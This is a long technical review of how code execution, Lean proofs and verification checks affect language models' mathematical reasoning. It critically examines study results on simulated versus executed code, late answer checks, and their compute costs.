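The last line splits the claim into forty cases and tests each one. The proof works, but the theorem includes the condition `n < 40`, so anyone can see which values of `n` it covers. Without that condition the claim is false, and Lean would reject any attempt to prove it.

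The loop is the same as in tool-integrated reasoning, but an error message now means that the argument itself has a gap or a mistake. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Axiom Math's system, AxiomProver, takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and develops a proof. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam exam, a very hard contest for undergraduates, eight of them within the exam time. By May 2026, five journals had accepted human-written papers that contained its proofs.

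More tool feedback also seems to help here. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), which covers 200 graduate-level problems, models that ran more Lean code tended to solve more of them. The strongest began running code early, while weaker ones sometimes searched the library repeatedly for theorems that don't exist. On PyMath, more calls went with weaker arguments. The two results are compatible because Lean's checker rejects a proof with a missing step, while a model can reach a correct final answer through an incomplete argument. The Lean correlation is modest, though. GPT-5 did well with few calls, and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly with many.

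Formal proofs take a lot of computation and money. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 110 minutes and 7 million tokens for the 652-line proof of the exam's first problem. Opus 5 had a limit of 256,000 tokens for each written IMO proof, though the comparison is rough because the two systems solved different problems. Dekoninck and colleagues put the cost of some recent Lean systems at more than $50 per problem. Much of research mathematics is also still hard to state formally, and *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) predicts that until this changes, people and models will continue to grade most proofs in ordinary language.

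A proof checker also leaves the translation of the problem unchecked. *FaithSieve* (2026) and *ProofStudio* (2026) stress that a successful check is useful only if the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. If a model leaves out the word "distinct", Lean will verify a proof of the wrong theorem, just as Python will count the wrong set. Lean's `sorry` command also lets an author skip a proof, so reviewers have to look for it. A person can do both checks fairly quickly because they only require reading the statement, definitions and assumptions.

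Sorani and colleagues place these tools on a "trust spectrum", with numerical checks at the bottom, computer algebra in the middle and formal proof at the top. Their Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, shows why numerical checks rank lowest. Each of its ten problems concerns a formula for a constant such as $\pi$ or $e$. These formulas are easy to test to many decimal places but hard to prove. Close agreement can be accidental, as with $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$, which is within a trillionth of a whole number but is not one.

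The challenge drew 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proof and more than a million lines of code. Submissions that used both Lean and computer algebra had correct written proofs more often than those that used only one of them. This doesn't prove that the combination improves an argument, because the more capable participants may have used more tools. But if running code generally made written proofs worse, one would expect the opposite result.

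## Does the gain come from writing code or from running it?

Lean proofs and Python programs have an advantage over written arguments because a machine carries out what the model wrote. This may be the only reason an interpreter helps. But writing a program also makes the model name its quantities, set the limits of its loops and order its steps before anything runs. Hwang and colleagues think this kind of notation suits mathematics. If they are right, writing code should help a model even when nothing executes it, which would support their code-first format. If only execution helps, any format should work as long as the right calculation runs.

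Comparing a text-only model with one that has Python can't show whether the gain comes from writing code or from running it, because the model with Python does both. Tong and colleagues separated the two by adding a condition in which the model writes code and then works out the result itself, without running it.

### The same program, simulated and run

They tested three ways of answering. In the words-only condition, the model reasons in prose and may not write code. In the simulated condition, it writes a Python program and works out in the same response what the program would return. In the executed condition, Python runs the same program, and the program's output counts as the answer.

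The 40 kinds of task included arithmetic, sorting, string matching, graph algorithms and optimisation puzzles such as the travelling salesman problem. Six models attempted each of the 1,113 problem instances three times. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral, which specialises in code.

| Condition | Accuracy | Gain over the row above | 95% interval for the gain |
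|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 17.21% | | |
| Code, simulated by the model | 17.37% | +0.15 points | −0.30 to +0.61 |
| The same code, run by Python | 48.84% | +31.47 points | +29.20 to +33.71 |

The interval for the effect of code notation rules out an average benefit of one point or more on these tasks. The average may combine small effects in opposite directions, since simulating code lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 1.2 points and raised Codestral's by 0.8. Running the code added at least 23 points for every model.

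Because Python ran the same programs that the models simulated, each attempt has one of four outcomes. Tong and colleagues give the two in which the methods disagree, and the other two follow from the accuracies:

| | Python's answer right | Python's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answer right | 15.76% | 1.61% |
| Simulated answer wrong | 33.08% | 49.55% |

When the program was correct, the model followed it to the right answer only about a third of the time. When the program was wrong or crashed, the model still got the right answer about 3% of the time. Tong and colleagues write the advantage of running code as

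$$\Pr(C)\,e_C - \Pr(\neg C)\,r = 0.3308 - 0.0161 = 0.3147,$$

where $C$ means that the program gives the right answer, $e_C$ is the model's error rate when simulating a correct program, and $r$ is its success rate when the program fails. Simulation can therefore win only if programs often fail and the model often makes up for it. Even the 1.61% probably overstates this ability, because a model can ignore its own program and answer the question directly.

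### A theorem about surface wording

Tong and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect that code is no worse than prose as a way of writing down a solution. They divide a solution into a core $B$, which determines the answer, and surface details $U$, such as variable names and phrasing. They assume that code and prose have the same core, and that prose has all the surface variation of code plus some extra variation unrelated to the answer. A simple linear predictor, which gives weights $a$ to the core and $v$ to the surface details, then has an average squared error of

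$$R = R_{\text{core}}(a) + v^{\top}\Sigma\, v,$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the surface details vary. The core term is the same for both. Suppose there is one surface detail with a weight of 0.5, and its variance is 1 in code and 3 in prose. The penalty is 0.25 for code and 0.75 for prose. Code can never have the larger penalty, although a predictor that ignores wording altogether does equally well with either.

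The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions, which rule out the possibility that the prose contains an idea the program lacks. That possibility matters most to people who favour words. In the AIME problem about $a+b+ab$, the factorisation $n+1=(a+1)(b+1)$ is a different solution from the double loop, so the two have different cores and the theorem doesn't apply. Language models are also not linear predictors, and Tong and colleagues present the theorem as intuition.

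They therefore tested the idea by translating programs back into prose and giving a model each question with either the translation or its own written reasoning. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that the translation lost something. The model scored 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with translated code and 56.5% with its original reasoning. In a separate test of the translation prompt, the translated version trailed by 13.3 points when the prompt had no examples and by 5.7 when it had five. Better translation closes some of the gap, and some of the rest may arise because written reasoning often includes worked-out values, which a description of a program doesn't.

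### How far the result extends

Unlike most competition problems, the tasks have known algorithms and answers that a script can check. More than half of the gain from execution came from six NP-hard tasks (problems with no known fast algorithm), where running code raised accuracy from 16.8% to 69.7%. The programs could call PuLP, a Python library for optimisation problems. If a program passes the whole problem to such a library, a model simulating the program has no steps to follow and must solve the problem itself.

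Ten of the 40 tasks also scored 0.0% in all three conditions. They include sorting, which any of these models should be able to program, so I suspect a mismatch between what the programs returned and what the grader accepted. These tasks cover only 106 of the 1,113 instances, so they dilute any differences between conditions only slightly.

Each program also ran only once, and the model never saw its output. The 31 points therefore leave out any benefit from interleaving, which may be large. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) reports that ordinary instruction-following models that could run code repeatedly and were given a few examples matched or beat models with expensive reasoning training.

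Most of the models were small or old by late 2026. Tong and colleagues also ran two stronger ones on 350 problem instances:

| Model | Words only | Code, simulated | Code, run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 149 of 350 (42.6%) | 145 of 350 (41.4%) | 175 of 324 (54.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174 of 330 (52.7%) | 116 of 158 (73.4%) | 107 of 138 (77.5%) |

They conclude that the main result generally holds. It does for GPT-5.4, which keeps a lead of more than seven points with Python even if every missing answer counts as wrong. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are much harder to interpret. They show a 21-point gain from notation, which the main experiment didn't find, but the count includes fewer than half of the model's simulated answers. If the missing answers count as wrong, reasoning in words scores highest, at 49.7%, against 33.1% for simulated code and 30.6% for executed code.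 Comparing only the problems that had a usable answer in all three conditions would be fairer.

Other studies disagree about how much notation matters. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice between code and prose determined whether larger models did better or worse on tasks outside mathematics that require a model to override what it has learned. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and controlled how much code it contained. Standalone programs improved programming but competed with complex mathematical reasoning. Material that combined code and text explained the reasoning gains better, which fits the view that language and code are useful together.

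If the gain comes from running code, the choice of programming language should matter little. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the same 1,353 school problems with solutions in words, Python or Lean. Both executable formats did better than words on a set of arithmetic problems, and the small difference between Python and Lean was not significant.

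### Programs that run and answer the wrong question

Running the code still failed on 51% of attempts in the experiment by Tong and colleagues. They sorted the failures by type, leaving out programs that ran but returned something the grader couldn't read:

| Model | Wrong answer | Syntax error | Crash while running | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.3% | 10.1% | 1.9% | 31.8% |
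| Codestral | 81.8% | 5.9% | 9.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.2% | 14.7% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6% | 17.1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.9% | 4.6% | 19.0% | 3.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.7% | 5.0% | 32.1% | 2.2% |
| All six | 70.4% | 9.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

An interleaved model could repair many of the crashes, but fixing every syntax error, crash and timeout would add at most about 15 points to the 48.8%. More than a third of all attempts would still be wrong, mostly because the program ran normally but computed the wrong thing.

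The share of failures that are wrong answers depends heavily on the model and the problems. *AlgoPilot* (2026), a system that chooses what kind of program to write, attributes 73–78% of failures by the open model GLM-5 to wrong answers, but only 19–34% of those by Qwen3-Coder. In 162 of Qwen3-Coder's runs, the program finished without an error and printed nothing. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) classified failed test cases for a range of models. Wrong answers made up 46.6% of failures on problems with a known fast algorithm. On NP-complete problems, a class of hard problems that includes many scheduling and routing puzzles, wrong answers made up 33.2% and crashes 44.1%. Nearly half of all crashes were syntax or indentation errors, caused by code that was cut short or by stray prose in the code block.

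In their July 2026 study of school algebra, Nath and colleagues separate protocol violations from programs that crash and programs that run but give a wrong value. A protocol violation occurs when the model breaks the rules for its output, for example by leaving out the markers around its code. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were protocol violations, so its score understates how well it could solve the problems. Other models failed mainly because their programs crashed or gave the wrong value. Overall, accuracy differed little between answering directly and writing code. The differences were statistically reliable for problems written as stories and as equations, but not for equations spelled out in words.

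Models can also compute the wrong thing on competition problems. *Magenta* (2026), which connects a reasoning model to Lean, sorted 14 mathematical errors made by a seven-billion-parameter model on the 2026 AIME. Four came from misreading or miscopying the problem, four from unsupported steps in the argument and only three from arithmetic, algebra or counting. In one case the model changed 17017 to 107017, and in another it solved the problem for $N = 1{,}000$ instead of 10,000. This is a small sample from one model, but it includes mistakes made before any calculation.

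On easy problems, running code may add nothing. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 grade-school math problems. The model solved 97.9% in words, 97.2% with a single program and 96.4% with code written and run step by step. Executing the code raised the same model's score by 23.5 points on the algorithmic tasks, where the calculation was much harder.

In one of Kutakh's problems, a man sends each of his three pen pals two five-page letters a week and takes six minutes to write a page, so he spends three hours a week writing. The step-by-step version answered six hours all eight times, probably because it also counted the letters he receives. It ran the steps one at a time and had several outputs to look at, but none of them contradicted the false assumption.

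A second problem shows that the benchmark itself can contain this kind of error. Pat's flower bed is 111 feet long, and her plants are one foot wide with 1.5 feet between them. She owns 17 plants and pays $6 for each new one. How much will it cost to fill the bed? Three formulas give three answers:

```python
bed, width, gap, owned, price = 111, 1, 1.5, 17, 6
print((bed // (width + gap) - owned) * price)          # 162.0
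print(((bed + gap) // (width + gap) - owned) * price)  # 168.0
print((bed / gap - owned) * price)                     # 342.0
```

All three of Kutakh's methods consistently answered about 162. The official answer, 342, ignores the width of the plants. Read literally, the problem gives 168, because 45 plants and the 44 gaps between them take up exactly 111 feet. Kutakh attributes the failure to the model's understanding but allows that the question may be ambiguous. Python evaluates each formula correctly, but the output doesn't show which formula matches the flower bed.

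### Learning from tools without using them

Even if running the code provides most of the gain, a model without an interpreter might still learn something from solutions made with one, such as which equation to set up or which cases to check. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* by rewriting tool-based solutions in plain language.

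First, GPT-4.1-mini solved problems by calling a set of SymPy functions, for example to solve a system of equations or compute an integral. It attempted about 25,000 problems, and the group kept the 11,600 solutions with correct answers. For each call in these solutions, a second copy of the model worked out the result in words. For example, where a call solves $x^2+y^2=16$ and $(x-2)^2+y^2=16$, the written version subtracts one equation from the other to get $x=1$, then finds $y=\pm\sqrt{15}$. Another copy checked this result against SymPy's output and allowed up to three retries. A final step merged everything into a single solution that never mentions a tool.

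The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, on these solutions and tested it without tools:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 41.2% | 43.1% |
| AMC (a US school contest) | 51.2% | 52.4% |
| MATH, 500 problems | 82.4% | 78.2% |
| GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.1% |

The losses are more convincing than the gains. The AIME percentages are consistent with a 90-problem test, on which the improvement would be two problems, while the fall on MATH is 21 problems out of 500. Huang and colleagues compare the trained model only with the same model before training, so even the gains on harder problems might have come from practice on any good set of solutions written in words.

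They attribute the losses to a habit of overcomplicating simple questions. One of their examples suggests that training may also have damaged the model's handling of ordinary language. In a question about the total weight of several animals, the yellow snake is 10 pounds heavier than the pink frog, and the red bird is 20 pounds lighter than the frog. The trained model took the 20 pounds to be the difference between the snake and the bird, and answered 270 instead of 260. It also called the blue beetle a "blue disgosition".

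Rewriting the solutions in plain language does avoid one problem, because it leaves the student model no programs to imitate. When Cheng and colleagues trained a student only on solutions that mix text and code, it kept writing programs even when it had no interpreter, and made up their output.

A newer method also runs code but records what happens inside the program. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, started with programs that correctly solve programming-contest problems. They rewrote the problems as stories, ran the programs with extra commands that print intermediate values, and had a language model turn those values into an explanation in words. During reinforcement learning, the student model also earned rewards for matching intermediate values, which gives it more guidance than rewarding only the final answer.

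Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.2% to 69.0% for Qwen3-4B, from 66.7% to 69.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 54.5% to 64.2% for a distilled eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. All three also improved on GSM8K, whereas Huang and colleagues' student got worse on it. The methods and starting models differ too much to identify the reason, but taking the numbers from a real run is a sensible way to keep mistakes out of the training examples. The student still has to do every calculation in words when it solves a new problem, and a long loop takes as many tokens as before.

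## Is running code after the answer is reached a fault?

Most of the gain from an interpreter comes from running code, but many programs run only after the model has its answer. Hwang and colleagues count this post-hoc verification as a fault, and Moshkov and colleagues at first discarded most solutions whose code only rechecked the text. But people often check finished answers too, and a check is worth running if it could show that the answer is wrong. Late checks vary widely in how well they can do this.

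### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose a model's written answer is right 70% of the time, and its check program confirms a right answer 98% of the time. (In the other 2%, the check itself has a bug.) How much a pass is worth then depends on how often a *wrong* answer also passes. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right, $s$ the chance that a right answer passes and $w$ the chance that a wrong one does. By Bayes' rule,

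$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,w}.$$

If the program reaches the answer by a different method, it might pass only 10% of wrong answers. A pass then raises confidence from 0.70 to 0.686/0.716, or about 0.96. If the program repeats the assumption that caused the mistake, it might pass 90% of wrong answers, and confidence rises only to 0.686/0.956, or about 0.72.

A check can improve accuracy only when it rejects an answer and the model then changes that answer. The table shows what happens to 1,000 attempts. In the last row, the model corrects half of the wrong answers that the check rejects and abandons every right answer that the check rejects.

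| | Check passes 10% of wrong answers | Check passes 90% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after a pass | 96% | 72% |
| Wrong answers caught | 270 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 14 | 14 |
| Final accuracy | 82.1% | 70.1% |

The weaker check takes as much work to run and gains almost nothing. In the AIME problem about $a+b+ab$, if a model had miscounted the primes and reached 71, a double loop would expose the error, but subtracting a typed-in 25 and 4 from 100 would confirm the wrong answer.

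The same program can catch one mistake and miss another. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes an attempt by a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters at an AIME problem about a lottery. Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and the lottery draws four. She wins a prize if at least two match, and the task is to find the probability that all four match, given that she won a prize. The model works out in words that 90 + 24 + 1 = 115 draws win a prize, so the probability is 1/115 and the answer is 1 + 115 = 116. It then runs the same sum in Python, which prints 116.

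That program would have caught a slip in the multiplication. But if the model had forgotten the 24 draws with exactly three matches, the text and the program would both have given 92. A program that lists every draw doesn't use the formula at all:

```python
from itertools import combinations
picked = {1, 2, 3, 4}
draws = [set(d) for d in combinations(range(1, 11), 4)]
print(len(draws), sum(len(d & picked) >= 2 for d in draws))
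```

This prints "210 115". It would expose the missing case but not a misreading of "at least two", because the model would write the same misreading into the program.

### The check that hid a fraction

Cheng and colleagues give an example of a check that made things worse. The problem asks for the number of different patterns when some count as the same, for instance because one is a rotation of another. Burnside's lemma gives this number as the average, over all symmetries, of how many patterns each symmetry leaves unchanged. The result is a number of patterns, so it has to be whole.

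The Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, before training with tools, applied Burnside's lemma in words and got 2420/32 = 75.625. The count must be a whole number, so this showed that the model had made a mistake. It then called Python once, at the end, with the flawed counts typed in. One line, `reflections_fixed = 16*C[8]`, set the total for the reflections by assumption. The program used integer division, which drops the remainder, so it returned 75. The model gave that as its answer, but the correct answer is 88. TRICE-30B, the version that Cheng and colleagues trained, also used Burnside's lemma, but it ran code at intermediate steps and reached 88.

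Before the call, the model had a visible sign of trouble, and the call replaced it with a plausible whole number. A different operator would have turned the same program into a useful check:

```python
total, symmetries = 2420, 32
print(total // symmetries)   # 75
print(total % symmetries)    # 20
```

The remainder of 20 shows that the total is wrong. If wrong totals were spread evenly, one in 32, or about 3%, would leave no remainder and pass this check. Real mistakes are less evenly spread. If the program multiplies a wrong count by 16, the total is off by a multiple of 16, and about half of such errors would pass. The check is still far better than one that can't fail.

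### What a late call costs

One argument against late checks is that they take extra computing time. After writing its whole solution and calling Python, a model has to process everything again to write a last sentence or two. Su and colleagues measure this work in prefill token equivalents (PTE). One PTE is the work of processing one input token.

Their measure separates two kinds of work. When a model reads text, it processes many tokens in parallel, so the limit is the speed of the processor. When it writes, it has to load the stored computations for all the earlier text at every token, so the limit is the speed of memory. For an attempt with $k$ rounds,

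$$\text{PTE} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(D^{\text{read}}_i + \gamma\, L_i\, D^{\text{write}}_i\big),$$

where $D^{\text{read}}_i$ is the length of the whole context at round $i$, $L_i$ is the length of the context when the model starts to write, and $D^{\text{write}}_i$ is the number of tokens it writes. The constant $\gamma$ depends on the model and the hardware, and it is 0.00163 for the Qwen3 model in the lottery example. The formula charges for the whole context in every round because Su and colleagues assume that the server discards its stored computations while the tool runs.

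In an example with a 500-token prompt, a 3,000-token solution that ends in a check program, a 100-token output and 200 closing tokens, the first round uses 500 + 0.00163 × 500 × 3,000, or about 2,900 units. The second uses 3,600 + 0.00163 × 3,600 × 200, or about 4,800. The check is responsible for this second round, which makes up more than 60% of the total although the model writes only 200 tokens in it.

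That share is probably too high, because the formula uses the length of the context at the start of each round. During the first round the context grows from 500 to 3,500 tokens. Using the average length of 2,000, the round would take about 10,300 units, and the check would take about a third of the total. If the server kept its stored computations, as many do during short pauses, the check would take about a tenth. The measure therefore understates the computation used by long written reasoning relative to tool calls.

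Su and colleagues tested PTE on a busy server with 256 simultaneous requests. The time the model spent generating text had a correlation of 0.93 with PTE and −0.38 with the number of output tokens. They report a sample of 100 and a p-value of 0.26 for the token count, but a correlation of −0.38 would be clearly significant in a sample that large. The p-value fits about 11 data points, so the test may compare averages for a few successive steps.

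The paper names four wasteful patterns and, for each, gives figures only from the model and benchmark where the pattern was most distinct. Cost is relative to the same model's attempts without the pattern.

| Pattern | Model and benchmark | Share of attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory use: an answer appears in the text before the call | Qwen3-235B-Instruct, 500 MATH problems | 81% | 1.77× |
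| Tool mixing: one attempt uses both web search and Python | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, web and calculation questions | 59% | 2.42× |
| Lack of tool priors: the call returns nothing or an error, often because the model forgot to print | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 33% | 2.15× |
| Format collapse: the call breaks the required format | Tongyi-DeepResearch, factual questions | 100% | none given |

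There is no estimate of how much harm format collapse does because every attempt showed it, leaving no unaffected attempts for comparison. Su and colleagues attribute it to training on a single fixed format. Renaming the tool from "search" to "google_search_tool" was enough to break the calls.

The 81% is therefore not an estimate of how often models in general run code late. It comes from a rule that flags an attempt when an answer or final value appears before the first call, whether or not the program used a different method. The instructions may also have caused the pattern. Su and colleagues' published sample prompt, which is for the web and calculation questions, requires the model to verify all calculations with Python before giving its answer. If the prompt for the MATH problems included the same requirement, the model was following instructions when it ran code after reaching an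 answer.

The 1.77 ratio does not measure how much the check alone adds. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 1.02 calls per MATH problem, so most attempts without the pattern probably called Python too. The ratio would then compare attempts that wrote out a solution before calling Python with attempts that called it sooner, and much of the difference would come from the written solution.

Su and colleagues also found that wrong attempts usually had a higher cost than right ones, even among problems of the same difficulty level, but they note that this doesn't show that the extra cost causes the errors. After they controlled for difficulty, the correlation between cost and accuracy was −0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. This is almost no evidence that a high-cost check harms the answer.

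### Checks that raised accuracy

The best evidence that a late check can help is also the oldest. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, added one request to the prompt for GPT-4's Code Interpreter, asking it to verify its answer with code. The model would judge its answer true, false or uncertain, and after a "false" it would usually revise the solution and check again. As a control, the group asked the same model to verify its answers in words. The table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark for five of its seven subjects and for the whole set:

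| Subject | No request | Check in words | Check in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 77.2% | 79.9% | 85.6% |
| Counting and probability | 70.6% | 72.5% | 77.3% |
| Intermediate algebra | 50.1% | 52.6% | 56.6% |
| Geometry | 53.4% | 50.8% | 54.0% |
| Prealgebra | 86.3% | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| All of MATH | 69.69% | 69.29% | 73.54% |

The control shows that the gain didn't come merely from asking the model to check its answer. Checking in words left overall accuracy unchanged and lowered it in four subjects, whereas checking in code raised it in all seven. The gains were largest where a program can easily test an answer by listing cases or substituting a value back into an equation. In geometry, where a program is harder to set up, code added less than a point.

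Answers that passed the code check were right 95.88% of the time, close to the 0.96 in the worked example. If the answers that received a verdict were right about as often as those that didn't, a right answer was roughly eight times as likely to pass as a wrong one. This ratio may overstate how well the check works, because a model can probably verify its answers more easily on easy problems, which it gets right anyway. Comparing answers that passed and failed on the same problem would remove this effect.

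Zhou and colleagues made such a comparison by sampling several solutions per problem and giving answers that passed the check more weight in a vote. This did better than a plain majority vote at every number of samples they tried, and giving more weight to answers that failed did worse. The weighted vote reached 84.32% with 16 samples, but much of that gain comes from sampling 16 times, so the figure doesn't show how much checking adds.

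In 2023, GPT-4 made many slips that a current model would avoid, so there were more mistakes for a check to catch. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found a similar benefit in *T1* for very small models, which still make such slips. They first asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model to verify sums of three-digit numbers. Its accuracy fell steadily as the sums grew from three numbers to ten, but fell much less when the model could write and run code.

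T1 applies this to whole solutions. The small model writes up to 64 solutions to a problem in words. For each one, it writes a program, runs it and decides whether the result supports the answer. A second copy of the model, trained as a judge, scores the solutions that pass, and T1 picks the answer with the highest total score. In the illustration, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. One solution gives a total of 250. The judge working in words approves every step, but the program check rejects the solution because the total is 260.

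T1 runs all its code after an answer exists, so its whole gain comes from verification. With the filter, the one-billion-parameter model scored higher on 500 MATH problems than an eight-billion-parameter Llama model did with a single answer. As Kang and colleagues increased the judge from one billion parameters to three billion and then eight billion, the filter's gain fell from 5.2 points to 4.2 and then 4.0. The model that wrote the check programs stayed at one billion.

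Kang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that a model is more likely to pick a right answer when the verifier rejects more of the wrong ones. With two candidates, each right half the time, a random choice succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose the verifier passes 98% of right answers, and the model picks at random when the two verdicts are the same. The model then picks a right answer 72% of the time if the verifier rejects 90% of wrong answers, but only 52% of the time if it rejects 10%.

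T1's limits fit this account. Its filter lowered accuracy in geometry and on the hardest level of MATH problems, where the difficulty is more often in setting up the problem. If the setup is wrong, a program written from it will match the wrong answer. The filter also can't recover a correct answer that it has wrongly rejected.

### Whether better models check because it helps

Stronger models check their work more often, but that doesn't show that checking makes them stronger. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues compared three models on a set of symbolic puzzles. Qwen3-8B solved 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 36.2% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10.3%. Qwen3-8B also abandoned failed approaches in 44% of its answers, compared with 9% and 7% for the others. Because the models differ in nearly everything about their training, the comparison can't isolate the effect of one habit.

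Their definition of verification also covers more than running a check. Another model read each answer and looked for signs such as walking through a sample input, considering edge cases or confirming that a loop ends. All of these can be done in words before any code runs, so the counts are weak evidence about code run after the answer is reached.

A training experiment gives better evidence. The group took 2,000 example solutions that Feng and colleagues had used and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them to show four behaviours: verifying, backtracking, splitting a problem into subgoals and working backwards from the goal. They kept 1,915 with the right answer. Each model then went through the same training with either the original or the rewritten examples. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems:

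| Model and stage | Original examples | Rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after examples | 33.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, after examples | 33.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, after reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, after examples | 52.1% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 65.6% |

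The gains of 6.3% and 10.7% that Payoungkhamdee and colleagues highlight are relative gains for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, equal to 2.1 and 4.8 percentage points. Qwen3-8B lost 8.4 points after reinforcement learning. They suggest that its solutions became much shorter and contained fewer words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait" and "check". When they started from a version of Qwen3-8B not yet trained to follow instructions, the rewritten examples raised accuracy from 42.5% to 45.4%, so the loss seems to depend on what the model had already learned. They also report a gain for a three-billion-parameter model, but its figures match those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in every column, presumably because of a copying error.

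All four behaviours changed together, so nobody can tell how much verification contributed. The original examples also contained late checks. In one, a program finds that three of 152 students take none of mathematics, science and English. A second program counts the students in each separate combination of subjects and gets 149, which confirms the answer. That check would catch a sign error in the first formula, and it comes as late as any check that Hwang and colleagues object to.

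Forcing a model to reconsider doesn't reliably help either. Each time a model tried to finish its reasoning and write code, the group replaced the closing marker with a word such as "check". Doing this twice barely changed Qwen3-8B's score on the mathematical tasks (from 28.9% to 28.8%) and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 32.9% to 29.2%. It raised the score of a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 18.6% to 23.9%, but "let" and "wait" worked about as well, so the extra thinking seems to have mattered more than the instruction to check.

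### Changing what the check prints

Two studies together suggest that running code after the answer is reached mostly adds time and does little harm to accuracy. Accuracy didn't measurably rise when ASPO made Lin and Xu's model run code earlier and more often, or when the edited *CoRT* examples shifted code from checking towards computing, though the *CoRT* model did use fewer tokens. These results don't show that late checks are useless, because neither study stopped its model from checking answers.

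A researcher could estimate $w$ in the formula above from existing records by taking attempts in which the model wrote down a wrong answer before its first program and counting how often the program's output matched that answer. This would show whether a model's checks are closer to the 10% case or the 90% case.

To find out whether the model uses the result, a researcher would need to combine the two tests suggested earlier, deleting a program and altering its output. The researcher would stop each attempt just after the check program and let the model finish it several times with the true output, with the check deleted, and with a false output that either agrees or disagrees with the model's answer.

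The value of the check is the model's accuracy when it sees the true output minus its accuracy when the check is deleted. If the two accuracies are equal and the model keeps its answer when a false output contradicts it, the check is a routine that doesn't affect the answer. If the model instead adopts any number that Python prints, the check matters, but a bug in the program can make the model abandon a right answer. When the output contradicts the answer, the model would do best to look for the mistake in both the argument and the program.

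Such a test would need roughly 1,900 attempts per condition, at an accuracy near 73%, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of four points, about the size that Zhou and colleagues found. It would need more if attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Sixteen attempts at each of the 30 problems in one year's AIME give only 480. The results should also be split by whether the program repeats the written method, because the effects of a check like the one in the Burnside example and of a full search could otherwise cancel out in the average.

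## Should language and code divide the work?

A model that runs code after reaching its answer in words does the same work twice. Hwang and colleagues object to all such duplication, which they call role overlap, and they designed the code-first format to end it. In this format, the model plans in words and does everything else in code. The format is worthwhile only if overlap does harm and a model can't learn to avoid it while still mixing words and code.

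### One derivation written twice

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, print two attempts at a word problem by models that alternate words and code. One third of a large pizza and 3½ cups of orange slices weigh the same as three quarters of a pizza and half a cup of slices. A cup of slices weighs a quarter of a pound. If $P$ is the weight of the pizza in pounds, then

$$\tfrac13 P + \tfrac72\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac34 P + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14,$$

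which gives $P = \tfrac95$.

In the failed attempt, the model converted cups to pounds on the left side but not on the right, so it wrote ½ where it needed ⅛. It solved the equation in words, made further slips and got 33/32. To verify this value, it put the same equation into a program, which printed 9/10. A later program substituted 9/10 into both sides and got 47/40 for each, so the check passed even though the answer was wrong.

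The duplicated work exposed the slips in the written algebra, because 9/10 did not match 33/32, and the model went on with the printed value. It could not expose the missing quarter, because the text and the programs started from the same equation. A new derivation from the question would have exposed it. The two sides differ by 5/12 of a pizza and three cups of slices, so 5/12 of a pizza weighs ¾ of a pound, and a whole pizza weighs 9/5 pounds. As with late checks, overlap is most useful when the second derivation starts from a different place.

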